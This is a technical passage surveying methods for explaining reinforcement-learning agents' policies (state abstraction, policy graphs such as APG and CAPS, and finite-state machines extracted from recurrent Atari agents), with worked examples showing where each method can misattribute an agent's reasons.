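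A person who sees only the groups has a similar problem. They can predict every move from the labels "S: left" and "M: $a$", but going left looks like a mistake, because it gives a reward of −1 and both moves from S lead to M. To understand why the agent goes left, they would have to know that $a$ gives a reward of 10 in X and 0 in Y, and the merger removed that information.

Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, describe the same failure in a four-state game. They credit the general point to Andrew McCallum, who observed in 1995 that the distinctions needed to represent the best policy may not be enough to learn it.

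Their solution is to merge states only inside an option, a small policy that the agent can switch on for several steps. In the example, the option would be "take $a$, whether this is X or Y". The agent still learns separate values for using the option in X and in Y, so it credits the 10 to going left. If the option ignores something important in some state, the agent learns not to use it there. An explanation could similarly show one label for M but separate values for X and Y.

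### Finding inputs that don't matter

Shared best actions can also show which inputs a good policy can ignore. Jong and Stone call a variable policy irrelevant in a state $s$ if a single action is best there whatever value the variable takes:

$$\exists a\ \forall s'\ \forall a':\quad Q^*(s',a)\ge Q^*(s',a')$$

Here $s'$ stands for every state that matches $s$ in all the other variables.

They tested this on Taxi, a game with 500 states in which a taxi picks up a passenger at one of four landmarks and drives to a destination. They ran Q-learning 25 times and used a statistical test to check whether the destination affected the best action. When the passenger was waiting at one particular corner, the destination didn't affect the best action anywhere on the map. Once the passenger was in the taxi, it mattered everywhere except in four squares, where driving north was always a best move. This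 comes closer to giving a reason than a list of moves does, because it identifies when the destination matters.

However, the result is about the best policies for the game, and a particular network could still respond to the destination before picking up the passenger. The test also can't show whether a network uses a relevant variable or an exact copy of it because, as Jong and Stone point out, each is irrelevant as long as the other is available. In the maze where every ghost has a shadow, either the ghost or the shadow would count as irrelevant.

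### Compressing an expert's policy

Abel, Arumugam and colleagues (2019), in *State Abstraction as Compression in Apprenticeship Learning*, ask how many groups an agent needs to make decisions similar to an expert's. In apprenticeship learning, an agent learns by observing an expert policy $\pi_E$. They want a grouping $\phi$, with a policy $\pi_\phi$ defined on its groups, that makes this quantity small:

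$$J[\phi]=|S_\phi|+\beta\,\mathbb E_{s\sim\rho_E}\big[V^{\pi_E}(s)-V^{\pi_\phi}(\phi(s))\big]$$

The first term is the number of groups. The second is the average value lost compared with the expert, over the states the expert visits. A larger $\beta$ puts more weight on performance and less on compression.

Abel and colleagues reject the seemingly simpler method of assigning one group of states to each action because it doesn't work for an expert that sometimes acts at random, it can make learning harder, and it doesn't allow a trade-off between compression and performance.

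They know of no efficient way to minimize $J$, so they minimize a different quantity:

$$\hat J=H(S_\phi)+\beta\,\mathbb E_{s\sim\rho_E}\big[D_{KL}\big(\pi_E(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid\phi(s))\big)\big]$$

$H(S_\phi)$ is the entropy of the groups, roughly the number of bits needed to say which group the agent is in. It is low when a few groups cover most visits. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the group's action probabilities differ from the expert's, and is 0 when they are the same. Rewards don't appear in $\hat J$.

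Abel and colleagues proved that a function of $\hat J$ is an upper bound on $J$, counting only groups that the agent visits more than a minimum share of the time. So a policy that closely copies the expert's actions can't lose much value. The bound is loose, and it gives no useful information about value once the average divergence is above one half.

Their algorithm, DIBS (Deterministic Information Bottleneck for State abstraction), works as follows:

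1. It puts every state in a random group and gives every group equal probabilities for all actions.
2. For each state, it scores every group by taking the logarithm of the group's share of visits and subtracting $\beta$ times the divergence between the expert's action probabilities in that state and the group's.
3. It moves each state to the group with the highest score.
4. It recalculates each group's share of visits and sets its action probabilities to the expert's average over the states in the group, weighted by visits.
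5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until almost nothing changes.

For example, suppose the expert goes right with probability 0.9 in some state and left otherwise. Group A has 60% of visits and a 0.5 probability of going right, while group B has 10% of visits and a 0.9 probability. With $\beta=1$ and natural logarithms, A scores −0.88 and B scores −2.30, so the state joins A even though B's action probabilities match the expert's exactly. With $\beta=10$, A's score falls to −4.19 and B's is unchanged, so the state joins B.

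Abel and colleagues tested DIBS on Four Rooms, an 11-by-11 grid with a reward of 1 in the far corner. The expert followed the best policy but made a random move 5% of the time. A policy with a single group of states lost about 0.45 in value compared with the expert, but one with two groups could nearly match it. At $\beta=1$, DIBS produced four groups, roughly one for each direction of movement, and its policy performed about as well as the expert. At $\beta=20$, it produced nine groups, which didn't improve performance further.

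They also adapted the method to Atari Breakout, where a neural network compressed four video frames into a code of 25 numbers and chose actions from it. Performance improved with a higher $\beta$ but remained below the expert's. In frames reconstructed from the code, the paddle's position and the shape of the bricks were much clearer at $\beta=2048$ than at $\beta=2$. This doesn't show that the policy uses those details, because at such a high $\beta$ there is little pressure to discard anything, and a detail can remain in the code without affecting the action.

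In the example with S, X and Y, suppose an expert goes left in S in 95% of games, goes right in the rest, and always takes $a$ in X and Y. Merging X and Y doesn't increase the divergence, because the expert acts the same way in both. It reduces the entropy, because the expert visits both, so merging them improves $\hat J$. The resulting policy gets as much reward as the expert on average, because it copies the expert's moves in S instead of calculating them from the merged states. Abel and colleagues wanted a compact description that supports good decisions, and the merged states provide one. But the groups still don't explain why the expert accepts a loss of 1 to go left.

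### Adding future actions

The policy similarity metric of Agarwal and colleagues compares later actions as well as current ones. It doesn't separate X from Y, which are at distance 0 because the agent takes $a$ in both and the game then ends.

Pavse and Hanna (2023), in *State-Action Similarity-Based Representations for Off-Policy Evaluation*, found that groups formed with this metric are unsuitable for estimating value. They study how to use recordings of other policies to predict the reward a policy would earn, so that engineers can check the policy before using it. Grouping similar state-action pairs helps when data is limited, because every pair in a group contributes to the same estimate. But if the pairs have different Q-values, that estimate must be wrong for at least one of them. The true value of $a$ is 10 in X and 0 in Y, so a shared estimate is off by at least 5 for one of the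 two.

Pavse and Hanna calculated the groups exactly on a three-by-three grid, where the agent loses more reward the farther it is from the goal. Groups formed by the policy similarity metric didn't match the Q-values. This is a very small test, but the same mismatch can occur elsewhere, because the metric ignores rewards and so states with very different values can be at distance 0.

Their own measure, called ROPE (Representations for Off-Policy Evaluation), compares rewards instead of actions:

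$$d(u,v)=|r(u)-r(v)|+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[d(u',v')\big]$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are state-action pairs. The second term is the expected distance between the next pairs, $u'$ and $v'$, when the agent follows the policy under evaluation. Pavse and Hanna proved that the Q-values of two pairs never differ by more than the distance between the pairs. Taking $a$ in X and taking $a$ in Y are now 10 apart. On the small grid, the ROPE groups matched the Q-values exactly.

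In tests with simulated robots, adding ROPE to a standard evaluation method reduced its error on eight of nine datasets. The exception was recordings of a half-cheetah moving at random. Pavse and Hanna note that when rewards vary little, as with random movement, the distances can shrink toward 0 and make different situations look the same.

This can also happen in the maze. Moving right earns 0 both in G, where it lets the agent escape the ghost, and in an empty maze. If the agent earns nothing afterward in either case, the ROPE distance between these two pairs is 0, even though the agent is in danger only in G. The danger shows only in the reward for the move the agent doesn't make, left, which is −10 in G and 0 in the empty maze.

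## Graphs whose nodes are groups of states the agent treats alike

A policy graph shows where the agent's actions lead, which grouping states by their best action alone does not. Each node is a group of states, and each arrow gives the probability that the agent goes from one group to another when it follows its policy. A reader can follow the arrows to see a plan, such as fetching a key and then opening a door. But if a node contains states in which the agent takes the same action for different purposes, the arrows leaving it mix several plans.

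### Building an Abstract Policy Graph

*Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) introduced Abstract Policy Graphs for deterministic policies. Ideally, the agent would act similarly from every state in a node, both now and at each later step. Checking this directly would mean following the agent forward from every state, so Topin and Veloso compare state values instead. They reason that states with similar values lead to similar future rewards, so the agent probably treats them similarly.

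Their algorithm, APG Gen, needs the policy, its state values and a sample of recorded moves, which can come from training. It describes each state by a list of yes-or-no features, and works as follows:

1. It discards any recorded move that the current policy wouldn't make.
2. It sorts the remaining states into one group per action.
3. In each group, it calculates how important each feature is for the state value.
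4. It finds the highest importance in any group and splits that group in two by that feature.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until no importance is above a threshold $\varepsilon$.
6. It draws the arrows. The probability on an arrow is the share of recorded moves from one group that lead to the other.

The importance of feature $f$ in group $c$ is

$$I_f(c)=(q_{f0}-q_{f1})\sqrt{p_{f0}\,p_{f1}}$$

where $q_{f0}$ is the average value of the states in which the feature is 0, $p_{f0}$ is the share of such states in the group, and $q_{f1}$ and $p_{f1}$ are the same for states in which it is 1. APG Gen ignores the sign. The square root is at most one half, so the importance is never more than half the difference between the two averages.

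In the maze, suppose the group "right" contains only two equally common states, F (food on the right, value 1) and G (a ghost on the left, value 0). The feature "ghost present" then has an importance of 0.5. Topin and Veloso set the threshold to the smallest difference in Q-value between the best and second-best actions, which is 1 here. Because 0.5 is below this threshold, F and G stay in the same node.

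### One action with two purposes

Topin and Veloso test their method in PrereqWorld, a simulated factory where some items are ingredients for others. In their four-item instance, the agent must make item 1. Items 1 and 2 each require items 3 and 4, item 3 requires item 4, and item 4 requires nothing. Making an item uses up its ingredients, and the agent can hold only one of each item. Every move carries a penalty of 1, except the move that finishes item 1, which carries none.

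Each digit of a state shows whether the agent has that item, so 0010 means that it has only item 3. The best plan from 0000 is to make item 4, turn it into item 3, make another item 4, and then make item 1:

| State | Items held | Best action | State value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | none | make item 4 | −3 |
| 0001 | 4 | make item 3 | −2 |
| 0010 | 3 | make item 4 | −1 |
| 0011 | 3 and 4 | make item 1 | 0 |

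Item 2 is useless here, so 0100, 0101, 0110 and 0111 have the same actions and values as the states in the table. The agent therefore makes item 4 in four states. It needs item 4 to make item 3 in 0000 and 0100, and to make item 1 in 0010 and 0110.

Only feature 3 separates these two purposes. Topin and Veloso don't calculate its importance for this group, but it follows from their formula if the four states count equally:

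$$I_3=\big(-3-(-1)\big)\sqrt{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12}=-1$$

The magnitude is exactly 1, the threshold that Topin and Veloso use for PrereqWorld. Their pseudocode splits a group only if a feature's importance is above the threshold, so the four states stay together. If it also split at equality, it would separate the two purposes. Their prose, however, describes the measure as the expected change in value when the feature switches from 0 to 1. That change is 2, which is above the threshold, so the group would be split.

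The result also depends on how often each state appears in the sample. If the sample counts every visit in complete runs from random starting states, 0010 appears three times as often as 0000, because the agent also passes through 0010 when it starts from 0000 or 0001. The importance then falls to about 0.87, and even splitting at equality wouldn't separate the states.

If APG Gen does split the group, the graph shows the correct plan and every arrow has a probability of 1. Otherwise, with equal weights, the node "make item 4" has arrows to "make item 3" and "make item 1", each with a probability of 0.5. The agent would seem to choose its next step at random, although nothing in this world happens by chance. For an agent in 0000, the graph would give a 50% chance of making item 1 next, even though item 1 can't be made without item 3. Topin and Veloso report that their graphs consistently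 predicted the right actions in worlds without chance, so their code may have separated such states in practice.

Topin and Veloso also use the splits to explain single actions. For each state, they list the features that APG Gen used to create its node and say that the agent is oblivious to changes in the others. Taken literally, this explanation leaves out the most important feature in state 0000. The agent makes item 4 because it doesn't have one, and if it had one, it would make item 3 instead. But APG Gen groups states by action first, and no state in the "make item 4" group has item 4, so feature 4 never varies within the group and APG Gen can't split on it. Topin and Veloso's example of a node description includes features that must be constant within the action group, so their code may handle this differently from the published procedure.

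### Features that cancel out

The formula considers one feature at a time, so it can miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose an agent is walking toward a door that is open when two levers are in the same position. It walks forward whatever their positions, but if they differ, it will need two extra moves to open the door:

| Lever A | Lever B | Action now | State value |
|---|---|---|---|
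| 0 | 0 | forward | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | forward | −3 |
| 1 | 0 | forward | −3 |
| 1 | 1 | forward | −1 |

This example is not from the paper, but the published formula applies to it. If the four states are equally common, the average value is −2 whether lever A is at 0 or 1, so lever A's importance is 0. Lever B's importance is also 0, and APG Gen therefore never splits this group, however low the threshold.

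Topin and Veloso argue that if no feature is important in a set of states, the agent treats those states the same, so they belong in one node. But here, moving either lever changes the value by 2 and changes what the agent does at the door. Splitting on lever A anyway would reveal this, because lever B would then have an importance of 1 in each half. An exact balance like this is probably rare, but a near balance also gives importances below a threshold of 1.

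### How well the graphs predicted behavior

Topin and Veloso randomly generated PrereqWorlds with 15 items, or 32,768 states. They built graphs from some of the states and used them to predict which features were important in others. The predictions were correct more than 93% of the time when the graphs were built from 10% of the non-terminal states, and 98.7% of the time when they were built from 80%. They think the errors come from always splitting on the most important feature first.

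They also predicted the agent's actions several steps ahead. In worlds where ingredients sometimes survive being used, accuracy fell steadily but never sharply as the number of steps increased. Each arrow's probability is an average over all the states in a node, and predicting several steps ahead this way requires assuming that the next step depends only on the current node. This assumption fails if 0000 and 0010 share a node, because the next step also depends on which of those states the agent is in.

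The graphs stayed small. Topin and Veloso tested worlds with between 32 and about 1.07 billion states. Each new item doubles the number of states, but the number of nodes in the graph grew more slowly than the number of items.

In all of these experiments, Topin and Veloso calculated the policies and their values with value iteration, a standard planning method, rather than a deep neural network. Every feature was a meaningful fact about the items. The results therefore don't show how well the method works with a network's estimated values, or whether a network responds to the features in the graph.

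### CAPS and its labels

McCalmon, Le and colleagues (2022) designed CAPS (Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summaries) to make policy graphs easier for ordinary users to read. They point out that the nodes of an Abstract Policy Graph have no descriptions, and that the graphs can grow too large when the policy is stochastic. CAPS handles both deterministic and stochastic policies.

CAPS records fewer than 500 steps of the agent's behavior and groups them by state, action and state value. It uses a clustering method called CLTree, which adds artificial data points at random and trains a decision tree to tell them from the real ones. The leaves then mark regions where real data is concentrated. Cutting the tree at different heights gives graphs of different sizes, and CAPS picks the height $l$ with the lowest score:

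$$\zeta(C_l)+\frac{1}{|C_l|}\sum_{c\in C_l}H(\Pi(c))+\alpha\,|C_l|$$

Here $C_l$ is the set of groups at that height. The first term, $\zeta$, compares each group's average value with the value the graph predicts from the groups the agent reaches next. As published, this prediction leaves out the reward for the move, so even a perfect graph can have a nonzero error. The entropy $H(\Pi(c))$ is 0 if the agent takes the same action throughout a group and higher if its actions vary. The last term is a penalty of $\alpha$ for each group.

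Action similarity therefore affects both the clusters and the choice of graph size. Putting F and G in one node adds no entropy, because the agent goes right in both, and it avoids a penalty of $\alpha$. Only the value error or the clustering itself could keep them in separate nodes.

CAPS adds labels after it has formed the groups. Users write simple descriptions such as "moving left slowly", and CAPS includes a description in a node's label if it is true of enough states there. It joins descriptions with "and" if they tend to occur together and with "or" otherwise. McCalmon and colleagues present adding labels last as an advantage, because badly chosen descriptions can't reduce the graph's fidelity. For the same reason, users can't detect a bad label by measuring fidelity. In Cartpole, one node's label covers states where the pole is standing up and the cart is on the left or in the middle,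 moving left or right. A reader learns very little from this label about why these states belong together.

In five small tasks, the graphs' fidelity was similar to or better than that of two earlier methods, except in a gridworld where Abstract Policy Graphs did better. McCalmon and colleagues also recruited 120 online workers for a study with Mountain Car, in which a car has to swing back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill. The workers saw a picture of the car and a graph, and had to find the node that matched the picture and predict the agent's next action.

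With CAPS, 70% of all responses had both answers right, compared with 16% for an earlier method by Zahavy and colleagues and 3% for Abstract Policy Graphs. The headline result of 80% against 10% counts only the 20 responses per method that took the longest. The other two methods' graphs had no text labels, so CAPS's advantage could come from better groups, the labels, or both. The study shows that people could use a CAPS graph to predict the next action, but it didn't test whether they understood the reason for that action.

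*A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) presents a later version that addresses "why not" questions. It changes the agent's action in critical states, where the choice of action matters most, and reports how long the agent would then take to reach its goal and how likely it would be to fail. This is useful evidence about consequences, but it doesn't show what the choice depends on, because the method changes the action rather than the inputs. In the user study, 68.2% of participants became more confident that they understood the agent, although people can also become more confident in a wrong explanation.

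### Graphs built from people's descriptions

Another kind of policy graph starts with descriptions of the states. A person writes a set of predicates, which are statements that are true or false in each state, such as "the pole is falling left". All states with the same true predicates form one node, even if the agent acts differently in them, and the graph records how often the agent takes each action there. A good set of predicates should keep those differences small.

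In *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs* (2021), Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao used a version of this method that Bradley Hayes and Julie Shah published in 2017. They used the graphs to answer three questions about an agent: what it will do in a given state, when it takes a given action, and why it didn't take some other action. For the last question, the method finds similar nodes where the agent usually takes the other action and lists the predicates that differ. In the maze, the answer could be "because there is a ghost on the left" even if the network responds only to the ghost's shadow, since the list can include only predicates that someone wrote.

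### Letting the graph control the agent

Climent and colleagues wanted to check such explanations without relying on human experts, so they built a new agent that looks up the current node in the graph and takes the action the original agent took most often there. They argue that if the new agent behaves like the original, the graph reflects the original's behavior.

With their first set of 10 predicates, the new agent often dropped the pole or left the track. They suspected that the network had learned to recognize a pole that leans but stays steady, so they added two predicates for this, one for each side. The new agent then worked well. It is unclear why these two predicates helped so much, because as published they apply only when the pole's velocity is exactly zero, which should be very rare. The code may have used a broader definition.

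Climent and colleagues then tested 105 trained networks. A run counted as a success if the pole stayed up for 200 steps:

| Who chooses the action | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Original network | 78.65% |
| Graph | 78.16% |
| Network or graph, at random each step | 72.95% |
| Network or a random action, at random each step | 5.54% |
| Random actions only | 0% |

The mixed agents make this a better test than a comparison of two scores. Replacing about half of the network's choices with random actions ruined its performance, but replacing them with the graph's actions hardly harmed it. The graph's actions are therefore largely compatible with the network's strategy. The two still didn't behave identically, since the graph agent failed more often between about steps 25 and 50, and the average movement of its cart correlated only weakly with the original's, at 0.26.

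The test can also reveal missing information. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, used it in Overcooked, a game in which two agents make and deliver onion soup. They measured how much reward is lost when the graph's policy $\pi^{PG}$ replaces the original policy:

$$\Delta R=\mathbb E[R(\pi)]-\mathbb E[R(\pi^{PG})]$$

In one kitchen, the agents have to pass things to each other over a counter. One original agent and its partner earned about 108 points there. The graph agent earned nothing when the graph's predicates left out the partner's location, even if they included what the partner was holding. It earned about 109 points when they included only the location, and about 117 when they included both.

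Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues reason that predicates that help explain an action should also help in choosing it. But they recognize that a graph agent that does better than the original may have captured a different policy. A small loss of reward can also be misleading. Graph agents built from an agent that acted completely at random came within about one point of its reward because both earned very little, even though none of the predicates influenced the random agent's actions.

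An agent copied from a graph could get many decisions wrong in some games and still score well. In *Ranking Policy Decisions*, Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) replaced a trained agent's less important decisions with a default action, repeating the previous action. The agent kept 90% of its reward while following its own policy in only 22% of steps in Cartpole and 42% in Pong. In other games, such as Space Invaders, it needed its own policy in more than 90% of steps, so a matching score there would be stronger evidence that the copy makes the same decisions as the original agent.

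*Policy graphs in action*, a demonstration from 2023, describes agents built from graphs as a way to validate the explanations, which goes further than this evidence allows. Such agents can validate the graph as a description of behavior, at least in the situations where someone runs them. But they can't rule out the problem of the ghost and its shadow, because a graph that uses one can match the behavior of a network that uses the other. *AEGIS-RL* combines abstract graphs with a search for situations that expose failures. This extends testing beyond ordinary runs, but it targets unsafe behavior rather than wrong reasons.

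A simpler way to choose between graphs is to prefer the one whose nodes leave the least uncertainty about the next action. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues give an example where this favors the wrong graph. An agent earns a reward for going up at a green light and a penalty for going up at a red one. It always goes up on green and left on yellow, and on red it picks one of the three safe directions at random. Green appears only 5% of the time.

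A graph that separates green from the other two colors can represent an optimal policy, but one that groups green with yellow can't, because an agent built from it would go up on green only one time in eleven. Yet the second graph has less uncertainty on average, because it separates the random choices on red, which are common but don't matter.

### Adding intentions

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also use graphs to say what an agent is trying to do. A person first proposes a desire $d$, defined as an action $a_d$ in certain states, such as delivering soup when holding it at the counter. The intention in state $s$ is the probability that the agent will go on to fulfill that desire, which the graph gives by adding up all the paths $p$ that lead there:

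$$I_d(s)=\sum_p P(p)\,P(a_d\mid\text{last state of }p)$$

If this probability is above a chosen threshold, the method treats the agent as having the intention. To explain an action, it then checks whether the action makes the desired outcome more likely.

This adds the outcome that a group of actions lacks, but an outcome that usually follows an action isn't necessarily the reason for it. Suppose there is a pellet at the end of G's escape route. The agent almost always reaches it, so a graph with the desire "eat a pellet" would explain moving right as a way to eat. But the agent would go right to escape the ghost even without the pellet. The random agent in Overcooked also appeared to have intentions in the rare states where random moves were likely to complete a task.

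Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge that the graphs aren't enough to properly answer questions about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Answering these questions requires a causal model, not just statistics about what the agent did, especially if the agent rarely or never took the other action.

*Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 830 short drives through cities, using 11 predicates and a threshold of 0.5. The paper could attribute at least one intention to the vehicle 75.7% of the time, and the graph's average probability that the vehicle would fulfill such an intention was 92.0%. That average is calculated from the graph's own probabilities rather than from a test, and it includes only states where they are above 50%, so it could never be below 50%, whatever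 the vehicle did.

Errors in the descriptions also affected the explanations. The data didn't include the color of traffic lights, so Montese and colleagues assumed that every light was red. When the vehicle didn't slow down at one, they couldn't tell whether it was running a red light or driving through a green one. In another drive, the map was missing part of a lane divider, and the graph showed the intention to change lanes only after the vehicle had started changing lanes.

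In the same drive, another car cut in and the vehicle braked. The method's explanation for why it would brake was that braking furthered a lane change to the left, with a 20% probability of raising that intention by 0.008. Montese and colleagues say the likely reason was something like avoiding an obstacle, which wasn't on their list of desires.

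## Small state machines extracted from agents with memory

The trees, groups and graphs described so far assume that an agent's action depends only on its current state. Many agents see only part of the state and have to remember the rest. Suppose a ghost approaches from the left and then passes behind a wall. The screen now looks the same as in an empty maze, but the agent should keep running. A rule that maps the current screen to an action can't make the agent run in one case and stay put in the other.

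*Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020) gives a very small example. An agent must reach a target with a probability of at least 0.9, but three possible positions look identical to it. Without memory, it can only go up with some fixed probability and otherwise go down. With two memory states, it can alternate between up and down, which meets the requirement.

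Engineers often give agents memory by using a recurrent neural network. At each step $t$, the network combines features $f_t$ of the current observation with its memory from the previous step, and chooses an action from the result:

$$h_t=\delta(f_t,h_{t-1}),\qquad a_t=\pi(h_t)$$

The memory $h_t$, called the hidden state, is a list of numbers (32 in the Atari agents below). The network recalculates these numbers at every step, and nobody assigns them a meaning.

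### From a network to a machine

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, turn such a network into a Moore machine. This is a finite set of memory states, each with one action, and a table that gives the next memory state for each combination of memory state and observation. Their method has five steps:

1. They run the trained network and record its features and hidden states.
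2. They train two autoencoders, which are networks that compress an input into a short code and then reconstruct it. One compresses the features and the other the hidden states. Every number in a code must be −1, 0 or 1.
3. They insert the autoencoders into the network, so that everything it sees and remembers passes through the codes. If the score drops, they train the modified network to match the original's action probabilities.
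4. They run the modified network and record which codes follow which. Each memory code becomes a state of the machine, each feature code becomes an observation, and each recorded step fills in a cell of the table.
5. They minimize the machine, which means finding the smallest one that behaves the same way.

Before rounding, each number in a code passes through the function $1.5\tanh(x)+0.5\tanh(-3x)$. The function is flat near 0, where its slope is $1.5-1.5=0$, and this makes the middle value easier to learn. There are about $3.4\times10^{30}$ possible codes of 64 such numbers, but only about 380 memory codes appeared in Pong.

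Koul and colleagues first tried the method on tasks where they knew the right answer. The agent had to match its action to a hidden mode. In one version the current observation revealed the mode, in another the agent had to work it out by counting steps, and in the last it needed both. The method found the smallest machine in 11 of 12 tests. In the other test, the modified network was right 98% of the time, and its minimal machine had 50 states instead of 10. Small errors in the codes can therefore make a machine much larger, and a reader cannot tell which states come from errors.

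### Which states can merge

Lecture slides from the University of Utah define two states as equivalent if every sequence of inputs produces the same outputs from both. Checking sequences of up to $n-1$ inputs is enough for a machine with $n$ states, according to IIT Kharagpur's *FSM minimisation*. Equivalence is the strictest form of action similarity. It compares the agent's actions after every sequence of observations, including sequences that would never occur in the game.

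Consider an agent that goes right when it sees food on the right or a ghost on the left. If the food or ghost disappears from view, the agent takes one more step to the right and then stays where it is. Its machine has five states:

| Memory state | What the agent saw | Action | Next, if it sees food | Next, if it sees a ghost | Next, if the screen is empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | nothing recently | stay | F1 | G1 | N |
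| F1 | food, now | right | F1 | G1 | F2 |
| F2 | food, one step ago | right | F1 | G1 | N |
| G1 | a ghost, now | right | F1 | G1 | G2 |
| G2 | a ghost, one step ago | right | F1 | G1 | N |

The usual procedure, which University of Cambridge's *Sequential Logic Simplification* outlines, begins with one group per action and then keeps splitting groups whose members lead to different groups:

1. N has the action "stay" and the other four have "right", so the groups are {N} and {F1, F2, G1, G2}.
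2. An empty screen takes F1 and G1 to another "right" state, but takes F2 and G2 to N. The second group splits into {F1, G1} and {F2, G2}.
3. No observation separates F1 from G1 or F2 from G2, so the procedure stops.

The minimal machine has three states. F1 and F2 have the same action but stay separate, because their next actions would differ after a single empty screen. F1 and G1 merge, although the agent is going to food in one and escaping in the other. Food and ghosts now lead to the same next state from every state. Koul and colleagues also merge observations that have identical effects, which leaves two observations, "something there" and "nothing there". The machine still predicts every action correctly, but it no longer distinguishes food from ghosts.

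### Cells that nobody filled in

The recorded games also fill in only part of an extracted machine's transition table. *MeMin*, Saarland University's tool for minimizing incomplete machines, preserves behavior only for input sequences on which the original machine was defined. For other sequences, the smaller machine may produce outputs that nothing in the recordings supports.

Suppose the recorded games never had two empty screens in a row after food or a ghost appeared. The last cells for F2 and G2 would then be blank, and all four "right" states could merge. The resulting machine would have two states and predict that the agent keeps running right forever once it has seen a ghost, although the real agent stops at the second empty screen.

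One of Koul and colleagues' main findings is that their Pong agent doesn't need memory. They based this on their smallest Pong machine, which had three states and 10 observations, and in which the observation alone determined the next state. But before minimization, this machine had 373 states and 372 observations. With almost one observation code per state, most codes probably occurred at only one point in the recorded game. A rule that maps observations to actions would fit that recording whether or not the network used its memory, and so would a fixed list of actions.

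Their evidence is better for Bowling and Freeway, where they concluded that the agents ignore the screen. In both games, the autoencoder gave every frame the same code, so the modified network couldn't use the frames to choose actions, yet it kept its full score without further training. The Freeway agent went up at every step.

### Looking for decision points

Koul and Fern later took a different approach with Mohamad Danesh and Saeed Khorram. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2021), they studied seven deterministic Atari games and three control tasks with some randomness. They found that minimal machines for Pong and Bowling put frames that a person would see as unrelated into the same state. In Ms. Pac-Man, one state covered the start of the game, a quiet moment in the middle, a moment with a ghost very close, and the end, when few pellets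 were left.

Minimization can also make an agent seem to react to its observations more than it does. One machine extracted from a Boxing agent was originally a chain of 1,097 states with no branches. The minimal version had 14 states, and in each the next state depended on the observation.

Danesh and colleagues therefore start from the full machine. They replace each chain of states that has no branches with a single arrow, unroll loops that the agent goes around only once per visit, and merge parallel arrows. They can also cut out the start and end of a game, when actions have no effect. These steps change only the drawing, leaving the decision points, which are the states where the agent's next state depends on what it observes.

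To study a decision point, they take two frames that lead to different branches and calculate how much each pixel contributes to the difference between their codes. They then use functional pruning to test whether the branches are needed:

1. They remove the least-used branch at a decision point.
2. They run the machine again. Whenever it would have taken the removed branch, it takes the most-used one instead.
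3. If the score falls by more than a set tolerance, they restore the branch.
4. They repeat this for the other branches and decision points.

These are some of their results, with the number of decision points in brackets:

| Task | States in the original machine | States after minimization | States after pruning | Score: original, minimal, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 384 (2) | 4 (4) | 271 (0) | 21, 21, 21 |
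| Ms. Pac-Man | 895 (34) | 9 (9) | 776 (0) | 3,060, 3,060, 3,080 |
| Space Invaders | 1,914 (35) | 11 (11) | 1,832 (0) | 1,820, 1,820, 1,820 |
| Cart-pole | 8 (7) | 3 (3) | 4 (2) | 500, 500, 500 |
| LunarLander | 1,389 (249) | 19 (19) | 1,321 (230) | 204.9, 147, 197.3 |

In LunarLander, the minimal machine lost more than a quarter of the score, although minimization is supposed to preserve behavior. This is likely because new landings produced sequences that weren't in the recordings, and the merged states produced arbitrary outputs for those sequences.

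### Atari agents that could play blind

The Pong agent won every point with much the same shot. Its simplified graph had one decision point, which the agent reached once per round before entering one of three loops. The table lists two decision points, probably because it includes the start of the game. The two frames that Danesh and colleagues compared were almost identical. The pixels that mattered most were around the ball and at the tips of the paddles, so a reader could easily conclude that the agent was aiming.

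The ball starts in a very slightly different place in even and odd rounds, and the branch depended on that difference. When Danesh and colleagues removed all but one branch, the agent still won 21 to 0.

In all seven Atari games, pruning also removed every decision point, so a fixed sequence of actions that ignored the screen scored at least as well as the original machine. Danesh and colleagues repeated the study with agents trained by a newer method, R2D2. These agents scored much higher in four of the games, with about 381,000 in Seaquest compared with 2,580 before. Pruning again removed every decision point.

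This is strong evidence that the agents didn't need to use the screen to get their scores, but they may still have used it. Danesh and colleagues note that pruning can change an agent's behavior, and in Ms. Pac-Man it must have, because the score rose by 20 points. The original Pong agent chose its loop by the position of the ball, so the pruned machine, which leaves out the ball, can't correctly explain that choice.

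*Ranking Policy Decisions* has a similar limit, since an agent can keep most of its reward even with many of its decisions replaced. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* also has this limit, as it simplifies a tree only if a statistical test shows that the simpler tree's reward is not meaningfully worse.

The games were also deterministic, so the same actions from the start always led to the same result. An agent that always responds to the same situation in the same way will therefore play an identical game every time, even if it reacts to every movement of the ball. Replaying its recorded actions without looking at the game would earn the same score, so an unbranched machine like the one for Boxing could come from an agent that watches its opponent closely.

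Danesh and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, replying that the existence of a good fixed sequence doesn't mean that a network will learn one. Most of their networks didn't, since the machines extracted from them had branches. Pruning also reveals facts that determinism doesn't guarantee, such as that repeating a single loop is enough to win every round of Pong. But finding out whether the network would respond to a ball that moved differently requires changing the ball's motion.

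One way to do this is to add noise. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), the game repeats the agent's previous action 25% of the time instead of executing the new one, a change called sticky actions. A program that memorizes good sequences scored 1,432 in Space Invaders without sticky actions and 148 with them. A DQN agent scored 673 without them and 687 when trained and tested with them.

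The same test could distinguish between the two interpretations of the Atari result. If a network kept its score under sticky actions and its pruned machine didn't, the network must have been using the screen to recover. The network might also lose its score, because an agent trained without noise may never have learned to recover. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* describes agents trained without noise that did much worse under even mild noise, while similar agents trained with it coped better.

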